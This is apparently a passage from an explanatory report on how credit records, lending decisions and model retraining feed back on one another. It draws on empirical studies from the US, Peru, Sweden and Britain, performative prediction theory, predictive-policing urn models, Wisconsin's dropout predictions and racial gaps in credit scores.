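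Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues avoided this problem in *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2016) by comparing two groups of bankrupt people. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, people give up some assets and the court cancels most of their debts. Under Chapter 13, they first repay part of what they owe over three to five years. Credit bureaus must delete Chapter 7 cases after ten years, but they choose to delete Chapter 13 cases after seven. So at seven years, only the Chapter 13 filers lose the mark. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel until then.

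In the first year after the deletion, the Chapter 13 group's scores were 9.4 points higher than they would otherwise have been. The gain shrank to 5.5 points in the second year and 2.2 in the third. Credit card limits, however, kept growing, and by the third year they were $1,328 higher, compared with an average of $2,784 before the deletion. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year because of deletions between 2008 and 2011, when mortgage lenders were strict. Dobbie and colleagues, whose comparison is more convincing than Musto's, found no sign of the later harm he reported, at least within three years.

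Both studies show that lenders respond to the mark, but they don't show that it is misleading. Dobbie and colleagues found that people whose bankruptcy had recently been deleted from their credit file were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than other people with similar scores. The rate among people who had never filed for bankruptcy was 19.3 percent. Lenders who refuse someone because of a bankruptcy may therefore be using accurate information.

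### A downgrade caused by the exchange rate

A mark that contains no information about the borrower allows a stricter test. Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, found one in Peru, where banks must rate each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) in a public registry. If banks rate the same client differently, they must all use the worst rating from any bank that holds at least 20 percent of the client's debt. Between 2001 and 2011, many Peruvians had loans in both soles and dollars, so a change in the exchange rate could push a bad loan above 20 percent of a client's debt and worsen the client's rating at other banks.

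Suppose, with invented amounts, that Rosa is behind on a dollar loan worth 1,900 soles and up to date on a loan of 8,100 soles. The bad loan is 19 percent of her debt. If the dollar rises by 7 percent, the bad loan is worth 2,033 soles, or 20.1 percent of the new total, and her other bank has to downgrade her. Luis owes the same amounts, but his bad loan is in soles and his good one is in dollars. When the dollar rises, the bad loan's share of his debt falls, and his other bank doesn't change his rating.

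Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers whom the exchange rate had put just above the line with borrowers just below it. The two groups' ratings differed by a statistically clear amount for no more than five months. Yet the downgraded borrowers borrowed less over the next three years, taking out fewer new loans in the second and third. They were also less likely to start borrowing from a new bank. All the banks had enough information to work out that the downgrade was bad luck.

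The same method helps separate the effect of defaulting from the effect of having the default on record. Among people who had received the lowest rating from every lender, Garmaise and Natividad attribute 25 to 65 percent of the later fall in borrowing to the rating itself, depending on how long after the default they measured it. The rest presumably reflects whatever caused the default. The rating's share could well be smaller in the United States, because in Peru a downgrade directly makes a borrower more expensive for a bank to keep. Peruvian banks must set aside money against possible losses, from 1 percent of a loan with a normal rating to 100 percent of one rated a loss.

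Downgraded borrowers were more likely to pay down their most delinquent loans over the next three years and to clear their credit card balances within one year, so the downgrade did not simply make its own prediction come true. They were also more likely to have left the consumer loan market altogether two and three years later. An American who left the market would eventually have a stale credit file. These exits are some of the best evidence that a lender's decision leaves later lenders with less information, a step that Blattner and Nelson had to infer.

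### Who loses when bureaus delete records

Deleting negative marks from credit files sooner could help people whom those marks keep out of the credit market. In 2017, American bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit files. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports modest gains for people whose records were removed. A year later, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt each rose by 6 percent.

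Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which the deleted records had been common and towards groups in which they had been rare. An invented example shows how people without a record can lose credit. Of 100 applicants who otherwise look alike, 20 have a public record and default 30 percent of the time, and 80 have none and default 10 percent of the time. A lender that accepts risks of up to 12 percent approves the 80. Once the records are deleted, the lender can't tell the two groups apart. The average default rate is 14 percent, so it refuses all 100.

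The economist Seth Zimmerman studied Chile's deletion of default records with Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson and Luis Opazo. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, he says that policies that restrict information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help." The American policy seems instead to have helped some of those people a little at the expense of others who resembled them.

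### Credit marks and jobs

A mark could also make someone a worse risk if it kept them from getting or keeping a job. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, tested this in Sweden, where anyone with a recent default has a nonpayment flag on their credit report and some employers check for it. Until October 2003, credit registries deleted defaults at the end of the third calendar year after recording them. From then on, they deleted each default exactly three years after its date. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore carried the flag until October 2003, or three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 carried it for three years. The change made little or no difference for people who defaulted late in the year.

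Bos and colleagues used those late defaulters to remove the effect of changes in the Swedish economy. They studied pawnshop customers, who often have trouble getting both credit and regular work. Deleting the flag earlier raised employment by about 3 percentage points in the year it disappeared. They estimate that deleting it one year sooner raised annual wages by about $1,000, four times the increase in borrowing.

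Employers' checks probably explain most of the rise in employment. Swedish lenders can see how many defaults a person has, but employers can see only whether a person has any. After the deletion, credit increased only for people who had had many defaults, while employment rose about equally for people with many and with few. If better access to credit had been the main reason people found work, employment should have risen mainly among those with many defaults. The comparison is only suggestive, because people with many defaults may also differ from those with few in how much they want to borrow or work.

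In the United States, Dobbie and colleagues matched bankruptcy cases to tax records for 3.5 million people and found that removing bankruptcies from credit reports had almost no effect on employment. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than about 0.4 percentage points. One explanation is that debt trouble is much more common in America than in Sweden, so employers learn less from it. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, 20.8 percent of American households were late on a debt payment, while fewer than 1 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and a similar share were behind on other loans. The American marks were also at least seven years old, compared with about three years for the Swedish ones. A recent default might still hurt an American's job prospects, but a study of old bankruptcies would not detect that effect.

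### Whether the loan changes repayment

Borrowers who pay higher interest rates default more often, but lenders charge them more because they expect these borrowers to be more likely to default. To test whether loan terms themselves affect default, a lender could randomly assign different terms to people who had already accepted the same offer. The studies of credit marks don't do this, but they do show that a borrower's credit file affects the interest rate. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, from the Becker Friedman Institute, reports that interest rates on new car loans fell when a bankruptcy was removed from the borrower's file.

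A British study, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2016), comes closer to measuring how a loan affects the borrower. It used data from a high-cost lender that assigned applications to loan officers at random, so two similar applicants could get different decisions by chance. For the average applicant, taking the loan immediately and permanently lowered their credit score, led to more defaults, and made standard lenders less willing to lend to them.

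Here the approved applicant ended up with the worse credit record, although the simplest version of the feedback loop predicts that approval helps. Liberman and colleagues explain this through reputation, since other lenders treat a high-cost loan as a sign of poor credit risk. The loan was also expensive to repay, and the overall effect on default does not separate the effect of the payments from that of losing access to cheaper credit. Either way, approval helps a borrower's record only if other lenders think well of that kind of loan.

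The evidence on whether more credit harms repayment is mixed. People use much of the credit lenders offer them. In Dobbie and colleagues' study, card balances rose by 59 cents for each extra dollar of credit limit. Musto saw the extra debt as the cause of the later missed payments. But in Dobbie and colleagues' data, borrowers' scores were still slightly higher than the comparison group's in the third year, which suggests that the extra borrowing had not badly damaged their finances. Three years may be too short to see the full effect, and a score measures repayment only indirectly.

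### Starting in a bad year

Early refusals and expensive first loans could have lasting effects if they determine what lenders see later. In *Effects of Entering the Credit Market in a Recession*, Ricks and Sandler (2022) followed 2.3 million Americans from their first credit account. A rise of one percentage point in county unemployment made people without credit a little under 2 percent less likely to open a first account. Recessions also changed which account came first. In 2007, nearly half of new borrowers started with a credit card and about a fifth with a student loan. By 2010, about 30 percent started with a card and 40 percent with a student loan.

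People can put off borrowing until the economy improves, so those who first borrow in a recession may differ from other borrowers. Nobody can choose the year they turn 18, so Ricks and Sandler used the unemployment rate in that year to predict the rate when each person first borrowed. The table shows the estimated effect of one extra percentage point of unemployment when a person first borrowed. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically different from zero.

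| Years after first account | Score, all borrowers | Score, if the first account was a credit card | Score, if it was a car loan | Total card limit, all borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.7 | +0.9* | +3.2 | −$84 |
| 4 | +1.2 | −0.7* | +3.2 | −$111 |
| 6 | +0.1* | −2.1 | +2.2* | −$181 |
| 8 | 0.0* | −2.3 | +2.3* | −$206 |
| 10 | +1.3 | −1.0 | +4.0 | −$35* |

On average, starting in a bad year did not lower people's scores. For a typical county in the 2007 to 2009 recession, where unemployment rose by 5.4 percentage points, the estimates imply scores about 15 points higher after two years. According to the paper's summary, this advantage lasts for up to ten years, but it had disappeared by the sixth year and was still absent in the eighth. People who started in a bad year did have less access to credit. Their card limits were lower for at least eight years, and their first mortgages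 were about $1,600 smaller for each extra percentage point of unemployment. Lower debt might help explain the higher scores.

People who started with a credit card did worse. Each extra percentage point of unemployment when they started raised their chance of being at least 30 days late on some account six years later by 0.9 percentage points. A bad start may have harmed their later repayment, but recessions also change who starts with a card. A student who would have opened one in 2007 might, in 2010, have started with a student loan instead.

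Other problems also make the average result hard to interpret. Unemployment at 18 can affect a person's education and wages, which may affect repayment regardless of how that person entered the credit market. The sample also leaves out anyone who never opened an account, including anyone a recession kept out of the credit market for good, which would be the most serious form of a poor start. Finally, Ricks and Sandler used the CFPB's old panel, whose missing files probably make some students' first accounts seem to have opened later than they did.

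Starting late seems to affect access to credit for longer than starting in a recession. In Cookson and colleagues' study, later-arriving immigrants took about nine years to catch up in card limits. *Intergenerational Mobility and Credit* (Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues, 2024) compared American parents who had opened their first credit cards within two years of each other, and used the difference in timing to predict their access to credit in the mid-2000s. Its estimates, which also draw on deleted bankruptcies and foreclosures, suggest that 10 percent more unused credit while a child was growing up raised the child's earnings at ages 25 to 35 by 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

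People who opened a card in 1970 may have differed from those who waited until 1972, for example in income or how carefully they planned. Braxton and colleagues also warn against generalizing from people who have been bankrupt, because such people are more sensitive to credit than most. Using an economic model, they calculate that this makes their estimate from deleted marks about 22 percent too high. A larger question is how much early disadvantages explain the gaps in scores between racial and income groups.

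### Changing behavior to suit the score

Borrowers also change how they repay because their repayment is being recorded. In economic theory, a credit bureau encourages borrowers to repay because they would lose future loans if they defaulted. Gibbs and colleagues describe a model in which this incentive is strongest when the bureau records only defaults, not on-time payments. The Peruvian borrowers who paid down their worst loans after a downgrade seem to have responded to this incentive, though the downgrade may also have left them with fewer ways to borrow.

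Bos and Nakamura (2013) used the Swedish rule change to study repayment in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* and found that people were less likely to default when the registry kept their old defaults for longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mark on someone's record produces the behavior it predicts. Fewer than 27 percent defaulted again within two years of deletion. Either most of them had never been permanently bad risks, or a clean record gave them a reason to be careful. The effect on access to credit is less certain. The 2013 version of the study reports that keeping records longer increased access, but Bos and colleagues cite a 2014 version as finding that keeping them for less time increased it.

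Borrowers can also time their applications. Among the Americans whose bankruptcy records were deleted from their credit reports between 2008 and 2011, mortgages jumped in the same quarter as the deletion. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that people knew the deletion date or were applying often enough to benefit at once.

Paying on time makes someone a better risk, but other ways to improve a score change only the number. A hard inquiry can lower a score, so some lenders now advertise that they check applicants' files without one. If Dana applies to such a lender in March and to another in April, the second lender cannot see the first application. Gibbs and colleagues point out that this makes the file less useful to everyone else. People may also take out a loan mainly to create a payment history. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports a randomized trial in which a loan designed for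 this purpose had no average effect on scores, because it helped people without other loans and hurt people who already had them.

### How strong each link is

The strongest evidence is that a mark on a person's credit file leads to less credit. This happens in both the United States and Peru, and in Peru it holds even when the mark is due to luck. There is also fair evidence that people shut out of credit stay out, which leaves their files with less new information. The evidence that a mark or a refusal makes people worse at repaying is much weaker. Evidence on jobs in Sweden and on Americans who got their first credit card in a recession gives this claim some support, but Peruvian borrowers paid down bad debts after a downgrade, and British applicants for high-cost loans were better off without them.

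The studies of marks also all concern people who had already borrowed. They say little about someone like Dana before her first card.

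## What happens when a model is retrained on data it helped to produce

When developers rebuild a credit score, part of their new data reflects decisions that lenders made with the old one. Repeated retraining could gradually correct a score's mistakes or preserve them. Evidence on individual steps in this cycle is not enough to establish which will happen, and most work on the question is mathematical. The answer depends largely on how strongly people respond to predictions and on whose outcomes the developer can see.

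The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast would change what people did and so make the forecast wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster could allow for this effect. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts their argument. If the outcome depends on the forecast without any sudden jumps, at least one forecast comes true after publication. Suppose a candidate would win 20 percent of the vote after a forecast of zero, and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the vote. A forecast of 40 percent then produces a vote of 40 percent.

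### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the modern framework. In it, θ stands for a model's settings, such as the weights in a scorecard. The data come from D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people make decisions with model θ, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution. If a lender changes the weights in its scorecard, it charges different people high interest rates, and different people may default.

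The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ),

where z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is a penalty for prediction error. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. When predictions have no effect on the data, the two conditions are equivalent.

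Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which works equally well as a loan. Applicants come in two types, X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts that a share 0.5 + θX of each type will repay, and the share that actually repays is

0.5 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the effect of an applicant's type, and ε is the effect of the prediction. If both are 0.2 and the lender predicts a 50 percent chance of repayment for everyone (θ = 0), 70 percent of the first type and 30 percent of the second repay. Once the lender predicts a difference between the types, it gives the first type better terms and the second type worse ones, which widens the gap in repayment.

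With squared error as the loss, each round of retraining sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2 × the previous θ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. But the model with the lowest performative risk has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333.

| Model | Predicted repayment, X = 1 (%) | Actual, X = 1 (%) | Predicted repayment, X = −1 (%) | Actual, X = −1 (%) | Average squared error |
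|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for all, θ = 0 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 0.2500 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0.1875 |
| Lowest loss, θ = 0.333 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 0.1833 |

The lowest-loss model exaggerates the difference between the types, so its predictions are wrong on average. It still has a smaller error than the stable model because it pushes repayment rates away from 50 percent, and outcomes are easier to predict when nearly everyone repays or nearly everyone defaults. On the stable model's data, the lowest-loss model's error would be 0.1944, worse than the stable model's, so it does better only after it has changed the outcomes. A model can reach a low loss by fitting the data as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering.

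The stable model is perfectly calibrated, so a lender that checked it against fresh data would find nothing to fix. But applicants of the second type repay 25 percent of the time under this model, compared with 30 percent when the lender treats everyone alike. The lender can't discover the higher rate from its current records, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

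The result depends heavily on the sign of ε, which may sometimes be negative, as it seems to have been for the Peruvian borrowers who paid down their worst loans after a downgrade. With ε = −0.2, the stable model predicts repayment rates of about 67 and 33 percent for the two types, so the second type repays more often than it would if the model did not distinguish between them.

### When retraining settles down

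Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition on three quantities.

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. Formally, W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, where W is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes a little.
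- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the best model stands out clearly, so a small change in the data cannot move it far.

If ε < γ/β, retraining approaches a single stable model θ_PS from any starting point, and after k rounds

‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

In the loan example, β and γ both equal 2, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.2, and the distance to the stable model shrinks by a factor of five each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

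A second theorem bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L is the limit on how fast the loss changes as the model changes. Retraining therefore comes close to the lowest loss when predictions have little effect on the data. That is reassuring for the lender, but the theorem does not cover the applicants' welfare.

When the condition fails, retraining can cycle between predictions without settling. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a predicted fastest route that becomes congested because many drivers take it. An abstract example from Perdomo and colleagues fits an extreme version of this. An app predicts congestion on a road as a number from 0 to 1. If it predicts 0.5 or more, every driver avoids the road and congestion is 0. If it predicts less, every driver takes the road and congestion is 1. Retraining then produces 1,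 0, 1, 0 without end. No stable prediction exists because the drivers' response jumps at 0.5, and the economists' argument excluded such jumps.

Repeated retraining can also diverge instead of settling on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues simulated applicants who changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, without becoming any more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these changes were hard to make, but diverged when they were easy. The simulation started from a real credit data set, but the researchers specified how applicants would respond.

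The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. It is also hard to check for a real lender, because ε describes how the data would change under models the lender has never used.

Credit files add a further difficulty because a collection stays in them for years, whereas in the basic framework the data depend only on the current model. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next data depend on the current data as well as the model. Their condition for retraining to settle is stricter, ε < 1/(1 + β/γ). In one of their examples β equals γ, so the limit on ε falls from 1 to 0.5, and each new model equals 1 plus 2ε times the last. With ε = 0.6 and a start at 1, retraining gives 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing. With ε = 0.4 it settles at 5.

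A lender could instead wait to retrain until people have finished responding to the current model. Brown and colleagues find that, under their conditions, retraining converges without this delay, though waiting can sometimes speed up convergence when some groups respond more slowly than others.

### Mistakes that retraining never corrects

In these models, the developer sees everyone's outcome, even if the prediction has altered it. A lender can't see whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so retraining can also stop changing the model while it is still wrong, because the lender gets no new evidence about them.

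Suppose a lender needs 90 percent of loans to a group to be repaid, and the group would in fact repay 92 percent. The lender makes 20 trial loans and stops for good if borrowers repay fewer than 18. The chance of three or more defaults is

1 − (0.92²⁰ + 20 × 0.08 × 0.92¹⁹ + 190 × 0.08² × 0.92¹⁸) ≈ 0.21.

About one time in five, then, bad luck leads the lender to exclude a profitable group permanently. The lender's records show a repayment rate of 85 percent or less for the group, and retraining on the same 20 loans produces the same result every year.

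The opposite mistake, accepting a group that should be rejected, is less likely to last. A group that repays only 85 percent of its loans has a 40 percent chance of passing this trial, but the lender then keeps lending to it and sees the later defaults. Having several independent lenders also makes it less likely that a group is wrongly excluded everywhere. If three lenders each run their own trial, the chance that all three exclude the 92 percent group is about 1 percent.

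Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this kind of exclusion censoring. A system censors people with certain features if, from some point on, every model refuses them, so the system never observes their outcomes. The refusals may be correct, but the lender can find out only by approving some of these people.

Chien and colleagues describe four causes, and a small sample is only part of the first.

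- The original training data may leave out a group's good borrowers.
- Records may be less accurate for one group. In their example, 70 of 100 people have good outcomes, but errors turn 40 percent of those into bad ones. The data show 42 good outcomes, and a model that requires 50 percent refuses everyone like them.
- A lender may tighten its standards, for instance in hard economic times. In one simulation, a single adjustment to the first model was enough to exclude a group in every later round.
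- The features may change their distribution or meaning after training, as when applicants no longer have to disclose that they own a home.

In their main simulations, Chien and colleagues removed from the initial training data every good outcome in a group that made up 15 percent of applicants. They then retrained the model over 12 periods, with 100 new applicants in each. In the basic version, the model approved none of the group, compared with 58.6 percent when the initial data were complete. In six variants, it approved between 0 and 2.7 percent.

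The usual accuracy test, which uses only approved applicants, did not reveal the problem. In the basic version, the censored system did slightly better on that test, with an AUC of 0.795 compared with 0.779 without censoring. On all applicants, the AUC was 0.671 with censoring and 0.777 without it.

These results show that retraining may not repair exclusion, but they don't measure how often exclusion happens, because the researchers built it into the starting data. American credit data suggest that complete and permanent exclusion is uncommon, since most young people get a credit file by their late twenties.

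### When extra approvals raise later scores

A lender could try to prevent exclusion by approving more people from a disadvantaged group, but this can also damage their records. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when it helps. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. For a borrower who repays with probability p,

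expected change in score = p × gain − (1 − p) × penalty.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150 (these numbers, like the rest in this example, are invented). A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if their chance of repaying is above 75 percent. The lender earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $9 on a default, so it needs a 90 percent chance of repayment to break even. In a group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 95 percent chance of repaying, 30 have an 80 percent chance and 50 have a 60 percent chance. The lender approves the applicants most likely to repay first.

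| Applicants approved | Average change in the group's scores | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +8.0 | $10 |
| 50 | +11.0 | −$20 |
| 65 | +6.5 | −$65 |
| 100 | −4.0 | −$170 |

A lender that cares only about profit approves 20 applicants from a group. Approving another 30 costs the lender money but helps the group. If the lender approves 65 in total, the group gains less than it would have with 20 approvals, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. If it approves 100, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

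They used this curve to study two fairness rules. One requires equal approval rates in both groups, and the other requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. Each can raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score. Equal approval rates are riskiest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender does most of its business with the larger group and will choose a rate that suits that group. If it chooses 65 percent, the smaller group in the table does worse than it would with no rule. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay is sometimes safer, but it can also lead the lender to approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than it would with no rule.

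The case for extra approvals is stronger when the lender underestimates a group's scores, because it is then already approving too few people from that group. Scores for young immigrants in the United States seem to have been too low in this way.

In Liu and colleagues' model, a profit-seeking lender never lowers a group's average score, because they assume that any loan worth making also raises the borrower's expected score. That assumption probably doesn't hold for British high-cost loans, since taking one lowered the average applicant's score. The model also covers only one round of lending and treats refusals as leaving scores unchanged on average, so it omits the lasting harm of a thin credit file. They tested the model on the Federal Reserve Board's TransUnion records, but had to choose the sizes of the score changes themselves.

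Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy would also be better for the lender, judging each policy by the population it would create instead of by today's applicants. At the lender's break-even point, approving or refusing an applicant has the same expected cost. If approving a disadvantaged applicant at that point would leave them a better prospect than refusing them would, then putting enough weight on fairness reduces the lender's later losses. This result applies to a rule that helps the worst-off group and never lowers any group's approval rate. A rule that equalizes the groups may reduce approvals in the better-off group, so the lender benefits only if its gains from one group exceed its losses from the other.

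Valdrighi and colleagues also found a form of steering, in which a lender's results improve because applicants become worse risks. This can happen if the lender counts refusing a good borrower as an error. Refusing someone with a 40 percent chance of repaying is a mistake 40 percent of the time. If that chance falls to 10 percent, the lender makes fewer mistakes but the applicant is worse off.

### When a model decides where to look

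Some police departments use software that sends officers to areas with more recorded crime. The officers then record the crimes they find there, and those records affect where the software sends them next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls.

1. The department draws a ball at random, red for area A or black for area B.
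2. It sends its only officer to that area and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. B's share of visits approaches 100 percent in the long run, although it would be only 52 percent if visits were proportional to crime. This happens because a visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, each added ball makes another visit to B more likely, and nobody records the crimes that continue in A. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split depends on chance and on how many balls of each color there are at the start. With one of each, every split is equally likely.

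Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because residents can report them no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but their formula implies that the remaining distortion can be small. If reports arrive at the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries, B gets 53.6 percent of visits, close to the correct 52.4 percent. If reports have only 5 percent of the weight, B gets 71 percent.

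In lending, bureau records of loans from other lenders serve a similar purpose, provided those lenders use different standards. The urn results are theoretical and assume that patrols do not deter crime and that residents in both areas report it equally well. Ensign and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, in which a commercial system, PredPol, kept sending officers to the same neighborhoods. That study used a synthetic population of likely drug users and did not track what happened after a police department adopted the software.

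### A prediction with little detectable effect

Wisconsin's public schools provide a test with real decisions. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran a system that predicted each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. Officials wanted the high-risk predictions to turn out wrong, because the label was supposed to bring help that would keep the student in school.

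*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that scored about 215,000 students and labeled them based on a cutoff. The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. To test whether the labels had any effect, the researchers compared students whose scores were just above or below the cutoff, since these students were nearly identical except for the label.

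| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

The results of the study, which appeared at a computing conference in 2025, are therefore consistent with either no effect or a substantial one. They also provide little evidence about students far from the cutoffs. The system badly underestimated many students' chances of graduating. White students with a predicted chance of about 35 percent graduated about 80 percent of the time. A successful intervention could make predictions too low, but this gap is much larger than the labels' estimated effect.

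One likely reason for the weak result is that a label did not trigger any particular action. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it gave them no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores. Nor did anyone systematically record what schools did. By contrast, a credit score below a strict cutoff leads directly to a refusal. The strength of the loop depends on how a model's predictions are used, so even an accurate model may hardly affect its own data if people do little with its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes that organizations rate each model by how strongly it can change its environment and how serious the changes would be.

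Wisconsin also avoided the lender's missing-data problem, because the state could see whether students graduated regardless of how the model had labeled them. Any effect of the predictions on students took years to reach the training data. The state retrained the models every year, but the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores were first available in 2013–14, so the first two of those five cohorts had none.

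A more effective tutoring program would have made retraining harder. For example, students with many absences might graduate 70 percent of the time without tutoring and 90 percent of the time with it. The first model flags them for tutoring, and 90 percent graduate. A new model trained on those results predicts a 90 percent graduation rate and stops flagging them. If the school then ends their tutoring, the rate falls back to 70 percent, and a later model flags them again.

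Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the training sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate to its developer but fails on the wider population. They also find that retraining on data that predictions have already distorted can improve the guarantees on a model's performance. They illustrate their results with real data on assignments to job training.

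## How much of the gap in scores comes from the scoring system

If refusals by lenders caused most of the gap in scores between groups, the low-scoring groups should have fewer credit files or fewer accounts. The best data show almost no such difference. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) links the credit files of more than 25 million Americans to census and tax records. The main sample covers people born between 1978 and 1985 and includes their parents' incomes. A second sample covers 1 percent of people of all ages. The data include credit files and VantageScore 4.0 scores for every fourth year from 2004 to 2020, and each person's race from census forms.

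By age 30, about 91 percent of people had a credit file. The rate was 94 percent for Black adults and 93 percent for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth. Black 30-year-olds had about 10 accounts on average, and White 30-year-olds had about 11. (The CFPB's estimate that only 2.7 percent of adults have no file is probably too low, because some files belong to people who are missing from the census, such as emigrants.)

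The scores on those files differ greatly. The table shows average scores in 2020 and the share of 30-year-olds who had been at least 90 days late on a payment in the previous four years. The last column shows the share of people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 who fell that far behind in the next four years.

| Group | Average score | 90 days late by age 30 (%) | Later 90 days late, from a score of 650 (%) |
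|---|---|---|---|
| White | 719 | 36 | 47 |
| Black | 621 | 73 | 61 |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50 | 52 |
| Asian | 746 | 20 | 39 |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 630 | 62 | 54 |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 740 | 20 | 43 |

The credit score gap between Black and White adults is already 95 points at age 25 and still 92 points at age 60. Parental income doesn't fully explain it. Black adults from families at the 90th percentile of income have about the same average score as White adults from families at the 25th. Average scores also differ by hometown. Among White adults from families at the 25th percentile, those who grew up in Brooklyn average 719 and those who grew up in Indianapolis average 629.

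Leaving out people without scores hardly changes the gap between White and Black adults' median scores. The median is 743 for White adults and 604 for Black adults, a gap of 139 points. When Bakker and colleagues counted everyone without a score as zero, the gap was 140. Credit refusals may still keep some people out of the files, but that cannot explain the gap.

### Unpaid bills in early adulthood

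To find out what explains the 88-point gap between Black and White adults in 2008, when the main sample was in its twenties, the researchers reweighted the Black adults so that their files matched those of White adults in one respect, then in a second and a third. They measured how much of the gap disappeared each time. Matching on authorized-user accounts, which let a young person inherit a parent's card history, removed 12 percent of the gap. Matching on the age and type of the first account removed 1 percent, and matching on late payments, collections and bankruptcies removed 65 percent.

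Few of these young people had large debts to fall behind on. Their most common problem was an unpaid bill, usually for phone, television, electricity or gas, that had gone to a collection agency. Among Black 30-year-olds, 36 percent had a recent non-medical collection and 24 percent a medical one, compared with 15 percent who were seriously late on a credit card and 14 percent on a student loan. The Census Bureau's abstract of a 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* gives more emphasis to loans, listing credit cards and student loans first.

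The change matters because lenders set credit card terms partly by the applicant's score, while phone companies generally charge everyone the same. Bakker and colleagues conclude that unequal terms are unlikely to explain most of the early delinquencies.

### Scores understate the later difference

At a score of 650, Black adults were 14 percentage points more likely than White adults to fall seriously behind on payments. The score was therefore too high on average for Black adults and too low for White and Asian adults, by the earlier definition of calibration. The error was largest among young adults because their delinquencies appear before the score has had time to reflect them. Bakker and colleagues estimate that a score that used race would widen the gap from 100 points to about 130.

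The Federal Reserve Board had found the same pattern in its 2007 study. Black borrowers repaid less well than other people with similar scores, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants repaid better.

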